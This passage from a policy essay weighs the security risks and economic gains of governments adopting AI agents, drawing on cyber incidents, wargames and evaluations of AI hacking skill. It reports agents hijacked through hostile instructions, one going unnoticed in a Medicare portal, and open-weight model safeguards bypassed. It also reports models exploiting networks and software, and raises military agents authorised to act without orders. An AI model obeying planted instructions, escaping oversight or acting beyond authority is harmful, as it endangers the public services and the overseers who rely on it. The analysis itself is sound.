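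The sample is also narrow. Many officials and researchers blame Russia for six of the eight attacks, and five of those six were aimed mainly at Ukraine. Ukrainian engineers may be unusually good at improvising, and Russia may be unusually willing to cause damage even when it wins no concessions. More importantly, none of the cases allows a comparison between a fast adopter and a slow one that suffered the same attack. They show that digital systems can fail badly, but give only indirect evidence on whether adopting more slowly would have left a country better off.

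None of the organisations depended deeply on AI agents, so their quick recoveries may not carry over to ones that do. Maersk moved about four-fifths of its normal volume because it still employed people who knew how to book cargo and load ships. Over two weeks, it lost about three days' worth of traffic, whereas a company that could handle only 30 per cent of its normal volume without its software would have lost about ten. The recoveries are evidence that an organisation's existing staff can replace software for a while, but agents are attractive partly because they reduce the need for such staff.

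A power grid also keeps supplying electricity when its control computers fail, because the breakers stay closed, but a benefits office has to make a new decision about every claim, so its service stops as soon as its AI agents do. An agent that only adjusts a system already running, such as a building's heating, might fail as harmlessly as the Ukrainian control computers would have if nobody had opened the breakers.

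Past failures were also easy to see, because screens went black, phones lost their signal and petrol stations ran out of fuel. A hijacked AI agent might go unnoticed for weeks, as the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal did. Recovery time for such a failure should include the period before anyone discovered the intrusion, so an office might take three months to recover even if it restored clean software in a day.

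If an update makes a hosted model worse, the supplier can return everyone to the old version at once, without anyone having to visit 8.5 million computers. A fault like CrowdStrike's might therefore last 78 minutes instead of several days. But the supplier cannot undo what the agents did during those 78 minutes. If 1,000 offices each let agents settle 800 cases in an eight-hour day, the agents would settle about 130,000 cases in that time, and someone would have to find the ones settled wrongly.

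### Estonia after 2007

Estonia is the nearest thing to a test of whether a highly digital country stays vulnerable after an attack. By 2007 almost all of its bank transactions were electronic, and it had just become the first country to allow online voting in a parliamentary election. The crude attack that spring overloaded websites but destroyed nothing. The largest bank's online service was out for about an hour and a half on one day and two hours on the next. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The only person convicted was a student in Estonia, who received a small fine.

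After the 2007 cyberattacks, Estonia kept digitising its services rather than moving them back to paper. It wrote a national cybersecurity strategy and created a volunteer unit of computer specialists who can help in an emergency. In 2008 it became the host of the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre on cyber defence. In the 2023 parliamentary election, slightly more than half of the votes were cast online.

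In August 2022 Estonia removed another Soviet monument, a tank near the city of Narva, and another wave of attack traffic followed. The government's chief information officer, Luukas Ilves, called it the most extensive attack since 2007 and said it had gone largely unnoticed. The two attacks had similar causes and used similar methods, but Estonia was much more digital by the second one. Websites everywhere had become better protected against floods of traffic, so Estonia's policies deserve only part of the credit for the smaller effect. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new digital service makes a country easier to hurt.

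Estonia has also prepared for losing its territory. Under an agreement signed in 2017, it keeps copies of essential state records in a data centre in Luxembourg that has legal protection similar to an embassy's. AWS customers whose only copies were in the damaged Bahrain region had no such backup. No war or major attack has yet forced Estonia to rely on the Luxembourg copies, so it is uncertain how quickly ministries could work from them.

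Estonia's most relevant experience for AI agents may be a security flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. In August 2017, researchers warned the government that the chip in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards had a weakness that could let someone forge the owner's digital identity. Estonia has about 1.3 million people, who use the cards to sign contracts, see medical records and vote. The government announced the problem within days, developed a fix that people could install from home, and suspended the faulty certificates in early November. Meanwhile, many people could identify themselves with a phone-based system that did not use the same chip.

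A flaw in a single component of Estonia's ID cards put many of the country's digital services at risk, just as a flaw in a shared AI model could. Estonia coped because it had a second way to identify people and could repair the cards remotely. It also had two months between the warning and the suspension of the cards' certificates, because the people who found the flaw reported it to the government.

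## When a weakness becomes leverage in a crisis

If a rival had found the flaw in Estonia's identity cards first, it could have kept quiet and waited for a dispute to exploit it. A hidden weakness is most useful to an enemy when the victim has the least time to recover. Fear of such an attack can make a crisis more dangerous, because both sides may see an advantage in acting first.

### The capability/vulnerability paradox

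Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, turned this fear into an argument about American military power:

1. A technology makes a military stronger.
2. The military reorganises around the technology and can no longer fight well without it.
3. A rival finds a way to disable it.
4. Both sides now gain by moving first. The rival would lose a normal war, so its best chance is to cripple its opponent at the start. The dependent side knows this and has a reason to attack while its systems still work.

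One of Schneider's examples is the radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. Old analogue sets are hard to read and need highly trained crews. A digital upgrade to one Soviet-designed system raised its advertised chance of a kill from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99. But the upgraded radar connects to a network that an intruder can enter, and crews who never learned how the old sets worked may not notice a false picture. Syria's air defences did not react when Israeli aircraft entered the country's airspace in 2007, and later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut the defences down.

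Schneider distinguishes a "digitally enabled" military, which can fight without its networks, from a "digitally dependent" one, which can't. The enabled force gives up some strength but makes a crisis more stable. Schneider thought that, with the technology of 2016, no force could be both highly capable and hard to disable, because attackers had the advantage in cyberspace. If defenders gained the advantage, the third step would fail and the paradox would no longer hold.

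Schneider later reduced the argument to how much a military depends on a capability and how easily a rival can exploit that dependence. Instability requires both to be high, because a military can safely rely on a capability that no enemy can reach and can easily absorb the loss of one it barely uses.

Her main historical comparison is oil. Combustion engines made armed forces much stronger and left them dependent on fuel. *The Petroleum Paradox* (2016), a study of how great powers respond to the threat of an oil cut-off, uses two similar variables: how much oil a country has compared with what its strategy requires, and how easily an enemy could interrupt its imports. Japan did badly on both in 1941. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer, and Japan's stocks would have lasted two years at most. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, partly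 to keep the American fleet away while it seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

The case only partly supports the argument. Japan, the dependent country, did strike first, but against a supplier that had openly cut it off. Japan was also the weaker side, whereas Schneider worries about a dominant power that becomes dependent.

### How AI agents score

As far as outsiders can tell, armed forces do not yet depend heavily on AI agents. The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, but its planners could have worked without it, though more slowly. Dependence in civilian offices creates leverage more than a reason to strike first. A rival could pressure a government by threatening to disrupt benefit payments, but a government would not start a war because its benefits office might soon lose its agents.

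Agents that read outside material are easier to exploit than most military software in one respect, because a rival can send them hostile instructions on the day of the attack and may not need access to the system beforehand. But an attack that works on one version of a model may fail on the next, and agents on classified networks read much less material that an enemy could have written.

Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that disabling one sensor among hundreds achieves little, while disabling the centre that processes all their data could blind a country. A rival has the strongest reason to strike first when it is confident it can knock out such a hub. A government that runs its agents on one platform or model is building such a hub.

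Schneider considers false data more dangerous than a shutdown. If commanders learn that someone has altered some of their data, and don't understand how the software combines its sources, they may stop trusting all of it. Agents that summarise hundreds of reports would be especially vulnerable to this loss of trust, because an attacker would only need to corrupt a few summaries and let the victim find out.

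### When striking first pays

An example shows how dependence on agents interacts with the reliability of an attack on them. A country that uses agents has a military strength of 100, which falls to 40 if the agents fail. Its rival has a strength of 60 and no agents. Each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined strength, so the rival wins 37.5 per cent of the time if the agents work and 60 per cent if they don't. The rival values continued peace as much as a 60 per cent chance of winning a war.

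The rival can attack the agents, which makes war certain, or wait and risk war anyway. If p is the chance that the attack works and q is the chance of war if the rival waits, attacking is worth 0.375 + 0.225p to the rival and waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.225q. The rival should therefore attack only if q is greater than 1 − p. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a country with better fallback that keeps a strength of 80 without its agents.

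| Chance that the attack works | Rival attacks if it thinks war is likelier than this (strength falls to 40) | The same, if strength falls only to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 10% | 79% |

A highly reliable attack is very tempting against a country with little fallback but much less so against one with plenty. In quiet times even a country with little fallback is fairly safe, because the rival has no reason to expect a war. A crisis raises the rival's estimate of q, the probability of war, and a weakness that was harmless before may then invite an attack.

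The dependent country has less reason to strike first than Schneider's fourth step implies. It wins 62.5 per cent of the time with its agents and 40 per cent without them, so it would like to remove any threat to them. It can bomb missile launchers or drone bases, but it can't bomb access that an intruder already has to its networks. Searching its networks for intruders would protect the agents better and would not start a war. The fourth step therefore applies better to physical attacks on data centres than to hacking.

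### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case of a possible rival gaining access in advance involves a group that American officials call Volt Typhoon. Microsoft described it publicly in May 2023. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partner agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had entered the networks of American organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, including some on Guam, where the United States has large military bases. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

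The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools, so there was little malware to find. Many of the victims held few secrets worth stealing, which led the agencies to conclude that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis or war with the United States. One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The security company Dragos reported that the intruders stayed in the utility's network for more than 300 days and copied information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid.

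China denies involvement. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing to win bigger budgets. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The American officials present took this as a tacit admission, though the remarks were ambiguous.

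The evidence that the intrusions happened is strong, since several governments and private companies found traces of them. Their purpose is a plausible inference from the choice of targets. They have caused no publicly known outage. The intrusions did not require the victims to use AI agents, so the case does not show that fast adopters attract more intruders. However, stolen agent credentials could make such intruders even harder to spot.

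### Why hidden access is hard to use

Hidden access to a rival's systems suits a surprise attack better than a negotiation. A government that wants a concession has to make its threat believable, but an intruder who describes a hidden way into a power grid tells the engineers where to look. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. A supplier can threaten openly because its customer can't end its dependence with a software patch. Hidden access could also disappear at any time, so its owner has a reason to use it soon and to combine it with military force while it lasts.

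Volt Typhoon is a partial exception. When the American government publicised the intrusions, it helped utilities remove the hackers but also told the public that China might be able to disrupt the water supply. If some access remains, American leaders have to consider it in any dispute over Taiwan, even though Beijing has never threatened to use it.

Timing is also difficult for attackers. The hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 needed months of preparation. A routine software update can cut off an attacker's access just before an invasion, and the attacker may find out only when the attack fails. Defenders are fixing flaws faster because AI finds so many of them, but attackers can use the same tools to replace the access they lose.

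The record of cyberattacks in war is unimpressive. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) explains that hackers could, in principle, blind early-warning radar, disrupt command systems or flood soldiers' phones with calls. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) compared the timing of both sides' cyberattacks in Ukraine after 2014 with the timing of violence on the ground. They found that the attacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and that hackers struggled even to respond to battlefield events. Data from Syria's civil war gave a similar result.

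According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, Russian cyberattacks may have helped modestly at the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and did negligible damage afterwards. Ordinary radio jamming gave Russian troops an advantage near Kyiv, and the cyberattack on Viasat's modems may have added to it.

Cyberattacks have also rarely won concessions. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled a database of cyber operations between rival states and found that only about one in twenty produced a concession. Many of those operations were spying or minor disruption that nobody expected to change a government's policy, so the figure probably understates what a serious attack could achieve.

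Most of this evidence does not count strongly against Schneider's argument. Ukrainian and Syrian fighters in the 2010s relied on rifles and artillery far more than on networks. They therefore scored low on Schneider's first variable, so the paradox predicts that hacking them would achieve little. The studies show that cyberattacks are weak weapons against forces that don't depend on networks, but their effect on an army that plans its operations with agents remains untested.

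### What players did in wargames

No nuclear power has suffered such an attack in a crisis, so researchers have studied how people behave in simulated crises. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. An equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In a second, more serious scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons.

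The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber tool that could probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons and told others that the neighbour had such a tool against them. For the remaining teams, both conditions applied or neither did. The teams wrote response plans and answered surveys but did not play against a live opponent.

| The team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the cyber tool, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
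|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, not vulnerable | 28% | Had no tool | 0% |
| Vulnerable only | 28% | Had no tool | 0% |
| Had the tool only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had the tool and vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |

The vulnerable teams held back, although Schneider's paradox predicts that fear would make them strike early. Many players on teams that were only vulnerable said the weakness made them more cautious about nuclear weapons because they weren't sure their own would work. The aggressive teams were those with the cyber tool, which they often planned to combine with air strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Players were given nearly identical, uncertain descriptions of the tool and the vulnerability, but they trusted the tool and played down the vulnerability. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without a tool still wrote a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear command into their plans.

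Some teams that feared losing control of their weapons did, however, give lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch them, or plan to let an automatic system do it. This reaction may matter more for AI agents than the fear of a first strike. A government that expects to lose contact with its military agents might allow them in advance to act without orders, which would make its military harder to disable but more likely to start a fight by accident.

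These results call for some caution. Each group had about 29 teams, so 21 per cent is only about six teams. The cyber tool was designed to be more effective than any real one is likely to be. The vulnerability also concerned nuclear command, where mistakes are especially frightening, so people may be much less restrained when the target is a rival's logistics software.

The think tank CSIS tested AI more directly in 2023. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations in which players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a rival whose level of AI varied at random. That level had no observable effect on the players' strategy. But the simulations didn't vary whether players could disable the rival's AI, so they don't show whether dependence on agents would tempt an attacker.

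### Equal and unequal dependence

If both sides depend on agents, each has something to lose from an exchange of attacks. Jon Lindsay and Joseph Nye have argued that interdependence in cyberspace encourages restraint for this reason. A government considering disabling its rival's payment agents would have to expect a similar attack on its own.

Mutual dependence worked this way in the wargame only while the stakes were fairly low. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of teams that had the cyber tool and were not vulnerable themselves used it, compared with about half that share of teams that were also vulnerable. In the second scenario the difference disappeared, and vulnerable teams were slightly more likely to use the tool. Some said they had to act before the neighbour did. Equal dependence seems to discourage the opening moves of a crisis but does much less once war looks likely.

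When one rival depends on digital technology much more than the other, a crisis between them is less stable because only the less dependent side can deter attacks by threatening to retaliate in kind. Schneider and Macdonald (2021) point out in *The Information Technology Counter-Revolution* that Iran or North Korea, cornered in a crisis, would have a dangerous incentive to attack American data centres or satellites. Neither country has much comparable infrastructure to lose. The United States could retaliate with bombs, but it would then be the one widening the war.

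Mutual dependence can also become unequal when one side recovers much faster. If two countries disable each other's military supply agents, and one restores its supplies in two days while the other takes 20, the faster country has 18 days in which only its rival is short of supplies.

The danger to a leading adopter depends on how much its rival has to lose. If China meets its targets for agents, it will have more to lose from a cyber exchange with the United States and may be less tempted to exploit American dependence on them. A slow adopter with capable hackers and little to lose is harder to deter. Most leading adopters also can't see how much a rival depends on agents or how well it could do without them, so they may misjudge whether the rival is as vulnerable as they are.

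### Deterrence by sabotage

One well-known proposal treats the vulnerability of AI as a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that any state trying to build AI strong enough to dominate everyone else or escape its makers' control could expect sabotage from rival great powers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the relationship between the major powers.

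A state might escalate its sabotage in stages, from spying on a project, to hidden cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, to open attacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to bombing the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make these stages clear to each other, so that none mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also wanted data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

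Critics doubt that the threat would work. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that governments can't observe a rival's AI progress well enough to know when it has crossed a line. Satellites can count missile silos, but a software breakthrough may leave no visible sign. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, questioned whether one attack would stop a project, since a developer can keep copies of its models and move the work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that nuclear deterrence has also had to work despite ambiguity, and that uncertainty about a rival's response can make leaders more careful.

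A deeper problem with the nuclear weapons analogy is timing. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, so a country with protected missiles can wait. Sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, so a state that suspects a breakthrough is under pressure to attack early, and a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its project and hurry. Schneider warned about these incentives.

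The proposal concerns projects to develop AI, but it could also harm adopters. Companies often use the same data centres to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. Cutting the power to stop a training run would also stop the agents running there, possibly including those used by ministries in countries that have no part in the race. Building data centres in a desert would protect people from an explosion but would not prevent the loss of service. If the UAE's ministries ran their agents at its planned campus in Abu Dhabi, an attack on training there could disrupt its own government.

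## What fast adopters gain, and the balance of effects

Rivals can still use AI against a country that refuses AI agents, and that country also goes without whatever agents would have added to its economy and defences. The case for adopting quickly is that these losses are larger and more certain than the risk of depending on agents.

### Attacks on utilities in 2026

Water plants usually run their pumps and valves with programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that may stay in service for decades. In April 2026, a few weeks after the United States began bombing Iran, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026), the FBI, CISA and the NSA warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting these controllers at American water utilities and had disrupted some of them. The agencies were most concerned about Rockwell Automation controllers that owners had left reachable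 from the internet, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Iran Conflict Spurs CISA Warning for US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

A larger wave of attacks followed in July. McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reported that an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found one Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone. CISA counted over 100 targets in at least 12 states that month, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Attackers most often got in through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem.

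The intruders used simple methods. CISA reported that they changed passwords to lock operators out and changed the controllers' network addresses, which disconnected them. Some towns told residents to boil their water, and some utilities ran their plants by hand for a sustained period. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also reports flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. It adds that several victims had similar equipment and networks from outside contractors, so a method that worked on one customer might work on others. This common-cause weakness is unrelated to AI. CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

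Responsibility for the July attacks is less certain. Spy agencies suspect Iran, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). But DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, found that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran without direct evidence. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* argues from Iran's record, which includes an attempt to raise chlorine levels in Israel's water in 2020 and attacks on American water systems in 2013 and 2023. The argument is reasonable, though another group could copy a well-known pattern.

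Only one of the year's main campaigns comes with public evidence that the attackers used AI.

| Campaign | Suspected attacker | Effect | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell controllers, reported in April | Hackers affiliated with Iran | Some disruption and financial losses | None known |
| American water systems, July | Probably Iran | Boil-water notices, flooding, manual operation | None known |
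| A British power plant, summer | Iran-backed hackers, according to *The Telegraph* | Four-day shutdown; no effect on the wider supply | None known |
| Siemens controllers, reported in August | Not named | Mapping of equipment, perhaps to prepare for disruption | AI-generated scripts |

*NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) describes the Siemens campaign. The hackers used internet scanning services to find poorly protected controllers, then ran AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring software, to read the controllers' memory and settings. The agencies judged that the hackers were mapping their targets before trying to disrupt anything. This campaign may overlap with the attacks on water systems, but changing the password on an exposed controller does not require AI.

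Experts who spoke to Sabin (2026) for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* thought that AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers need, but had not changed how they break in. A hacker who once had to buy a controller or study its manuals can now ask a model to write a script.

These attacks are good evidence that a utility can be a target without having embedded any agents, but weaker evidence that agents would have helped. The utilities had already partly digitized by fitting modems that let staff or contractors reach the controllers remotely, and the intruders used that connection. Senator Angus King described the capability/vulnerability paradox, without agents, when he told Congress in 2021 that the United States was both the most wired country in the world and the most vulnerable. The damage stayed small partly because people could still run the plants by hand.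 A utility that had embedded agents and let its operators go might have noticed the intrusion sooner but coped with it less well.

Attackers also target newer equipment. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts attacked systems that manage renewable energy in Poland in December 2025. Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring to infrastructure operators, notes that companies want AI to optimise this kind of infrastructure.

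### How well AI can attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

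The Zero Energy cyber test took five months to build, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. At that price, one attempt on each of 1,000 companies would cost $168,000, about 4 per cent of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid.

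Real companies would be harder to attack than the test network. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An alert team might well notice an intruder within 15 hours. A small water utility probably has nobody watching its network at night, so the test is more realistic for the weakest targets than for the strongest.

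Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top class, "Elite". Well-protected systems therefore still withstood a model that broke into every simulated company network it finished. This is encouraging for anyone who can afford that level of protection.

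The evidence that AI models are weak at attacking industrial systems is fading. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's range for industrial control systems, though AISI cautioned that it had got stuck in the office network that came first. A later version AISI received finished that range as well. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos asked ten unnamed models to plan attacks on industrial systems, and three of them produced working plans in about 90 per cent of attempts. Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out, and Frenos sells protection against such attacks.

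Iran has no leading AI company, but it may not need one. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight model for this work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the closed models of six or seven months earlier. AISI put the gap at four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten in 2025. An open-weight model's safeguards are also easy to remove. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's researchers also easily got the model to write attacks.

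If these gaps hold, a skill that appears in an American laboratory in January will be available to almost any government by the summer. A potential victim cannot delay this by adopting agents more slowly.

### Which defenders gain first

The same skills help defenders. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to Fasano and colleagues, this gave them a head start before attackers had a similar model. The head start lasted about five months.

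AI can also rule out some flaws before anyone finds them. Anthropic (October 2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. A test tries some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input within its terms. For example, one proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash from a memory error on any input up to a set size. Proofs like this used to be rare because they took years of expert work. The best-known one, for the seL4 operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

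A proof of correctness protects only the parts of a system it covers. Perfect code would not have protected the water utilities in July, because the intruders used controllers that anyone on the internet could reach. The utilities needed someone to disconnect the modems. During the Biden administration, the EPA tried to require basic security measures at water utilities, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

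Software makers and large companies therefore benefit first, especially those that AI companies choose as partners. Everyone else benefits when a fix reaches them, and the wait has become more dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period between the makers of the Firefox browser publishing a fix and users receiving it. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out. For all six versions, the model turned the published fixes into web pages that could steal a file from anyone who visited them. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

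The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since fixed it, so the next attack should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after the team had spent around $100,000. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

A simple calculation suggests that faster attacks add more exposure for organisations that install fixes slowly. Suppose fixes come out at random times, and one organisation installs all waiting fixes every 7 days while another does so every 180 days. If attackers need 60 days after a fix is published to exploit the flaw it corrects, the first organisation is never exposed, and the second is exposed for an average of 40 days per fix. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the first organisation's average exposure rises to just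 under 2 days and the second's to 88 days.

Many utilities have good reasons for being slow to install fixes. Akin Gump explains that fixing an industrial controller takes more planning than fixing an office computer, including for what to do if the fix fails. Paganini adds that an update may not work with equipment from other companies and that operators cannot simply undo it. A utility may also have to wait for its next scheduled shutdown to install an update. The NSA found in November that the flood of fixes AI has produced also causes failures.

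All this favours countries that use AI for security, which is different from embedding agents in services. A government can use AI models to search its software for flaws while its benefits office keeps paying claims without AI agents. The British government is testing leading models in its own cyber defence (DSIT and NCSC, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, 2026). Some of the best protection doesn't require AI. Dragos found that industrial companies that monitored their equipment thoroughly contained ransomware in 5 days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that buy it probably have better security in other ways, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference.

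The threat from AI-assisted hackers is therefore a strong argument for better defences, but a weaker one for handing half a government's operations to agents. Still, a country with many people who understand agents will probably find it easier to use them for defence.

### Diffusion and the rise of great powers

The case for wide adoption rests more on economics. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that spreading a major technology matters more to a country's power than inventing it. This differs from the older view that a country rises by dominating a few new industries early and collecting the profits. Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry. In his account, they raise productivity over decades, as one industry after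 another reorganises around them. The country that spreads them most widely gains an economic lead, which later supports its military power.

Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the second, in the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many industries. In the third, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to American companies outside the electronics industry making better use of computers. The successful countries needed more than a few brilliant scientists, and they trained many ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to local needs.

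On this view, a country that waits for agents to become safe may fall behind gradually, with no dramatic event. Suppose that agents raise a country's growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year. After ten years its economy is 10 per cent larger than it would have been, and it has that extra output every year. A rival's attack that halved output for ten days would cost 1.4 per cent of one year's output. By this measure, the gain from adoption far exceeds the loss from the attack, and waiting would make sense only if agents added almost nothing to growth. The effect of agents on growth is still unknown. Firms that use AI most broadly do better commercially, but this may be because successful firms find it easier to invest in AI.

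If Ding's theory is right and the gains take decades, a government loses little by waiting two years while it tests agents and trains staff. Waiting without preparing is dangerous because training engineers takes years. A large training programme would help with both adoption and recovery, since people who know how to adapt agents to a service also know a good deal about how the service works.

Two features of AI agents make the historical comparison less comforting for fast adopters. First, most countries import the models or the computing that their agents need, whereas a factory that installed electric motors in 1910 usually bought its power from a nearby station that no foreign government could switch off. Second, the larger gains may require changes that are hard to reverse, as they did with electric motors. According to the economic historian Warren Devine, these motors supplied about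 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and almost 80 per cent thirty years later. Owners gained little at first, when they replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left everything else alone. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor and tore out the old shafts and belts, after which they could not go back to steam.

Agents may follow the same pattern, with the offices that redesign their work most thoroughly gaining the most. Those offices also dismantle the most of what they would need if the agents stopped working.

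### A worked illustration: speed and retained capacity

The numbers in this example are invented. Let a be the share of a country's work that it has handed to agents, and d the share of its old capacity for that work that it has dismantled. Every country has a capability of 1 before adopting agents.

- While the agents work, capability is 1 + 0.5a.
- If the country loses its agents, capability is 1 − da.

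If q is the chance of losing the agents, average capability is

(1 − q)(1 + 0.5a) + q(1 − da) = 1 + a[0.5(1 − q) − dq]

Adopting more raises the average as long as the term in square brackets is positive, which requires q to be less than 0.5 / (0.5 + d). This threshold is 0.5 if d is 0.5 and about 0.83 if d is 0.1. The table compares a fast adopter (a = 0.8) with a slow one (a = 0.2).

| | Fast, d = 0.5 | Slow, d = 0.5 | Fast, d = 0.1 | Slow, d = 0.1 |
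|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Agents lost | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Average if q = 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.35 | 1.09 |
| Average if q = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Average if q = 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

The fast adopter leads on average unless losing its agents is very likely. Even a country that has dismantled half its old capacity comes out ahead unless it expects to be without agents at least half the time, and no known service has been that unreliable.

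Fallback capacity matters as much as speed. A fast adopter that has dismantled only a tenth of its old capacity still has 0.92 after losing its agents, while a slow adopter that has dismantled half has 0.90. The fast adopter is also better off while the agents work. A government that worries about dependence could therefore do more by protecting its old capacity than by slowing down.

Keeping the old capacity may reduce the gains, as the factories' experience suggests. Suppose a country that keeps d at 0.1 gains only 0.4a from its agents instead of 0.5a. Its threshold falls only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.8. But it does better on average than an equally fast country that accepts d = 0.5 for the full gain only if q is above 0.2. A country that expects its agents to work nine days in ten (q = 0.1) would therefore do better on average by dismantling more of its old capacity. Skills also fade,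 so d can rise over the years without anyone choosing it.

The formula also assumes that nobody attacks the old systems, which the July attacks on water utilities contradict. Its biggest gap is that it treats q as fixed, as if agents were lost at random, when a rival can choose when to strike. Suppose a rival can disable the agents for ten days a year. Then q is 10/365, or about 0.03, and a fast adopter with d = 0.5 has an average capability of 1.38, against 1.09 for the slow adopter. But if those are the first ten days of a war, the capabilities that matter are 0.60 for the fast adopter and 0.90 for the slow one.

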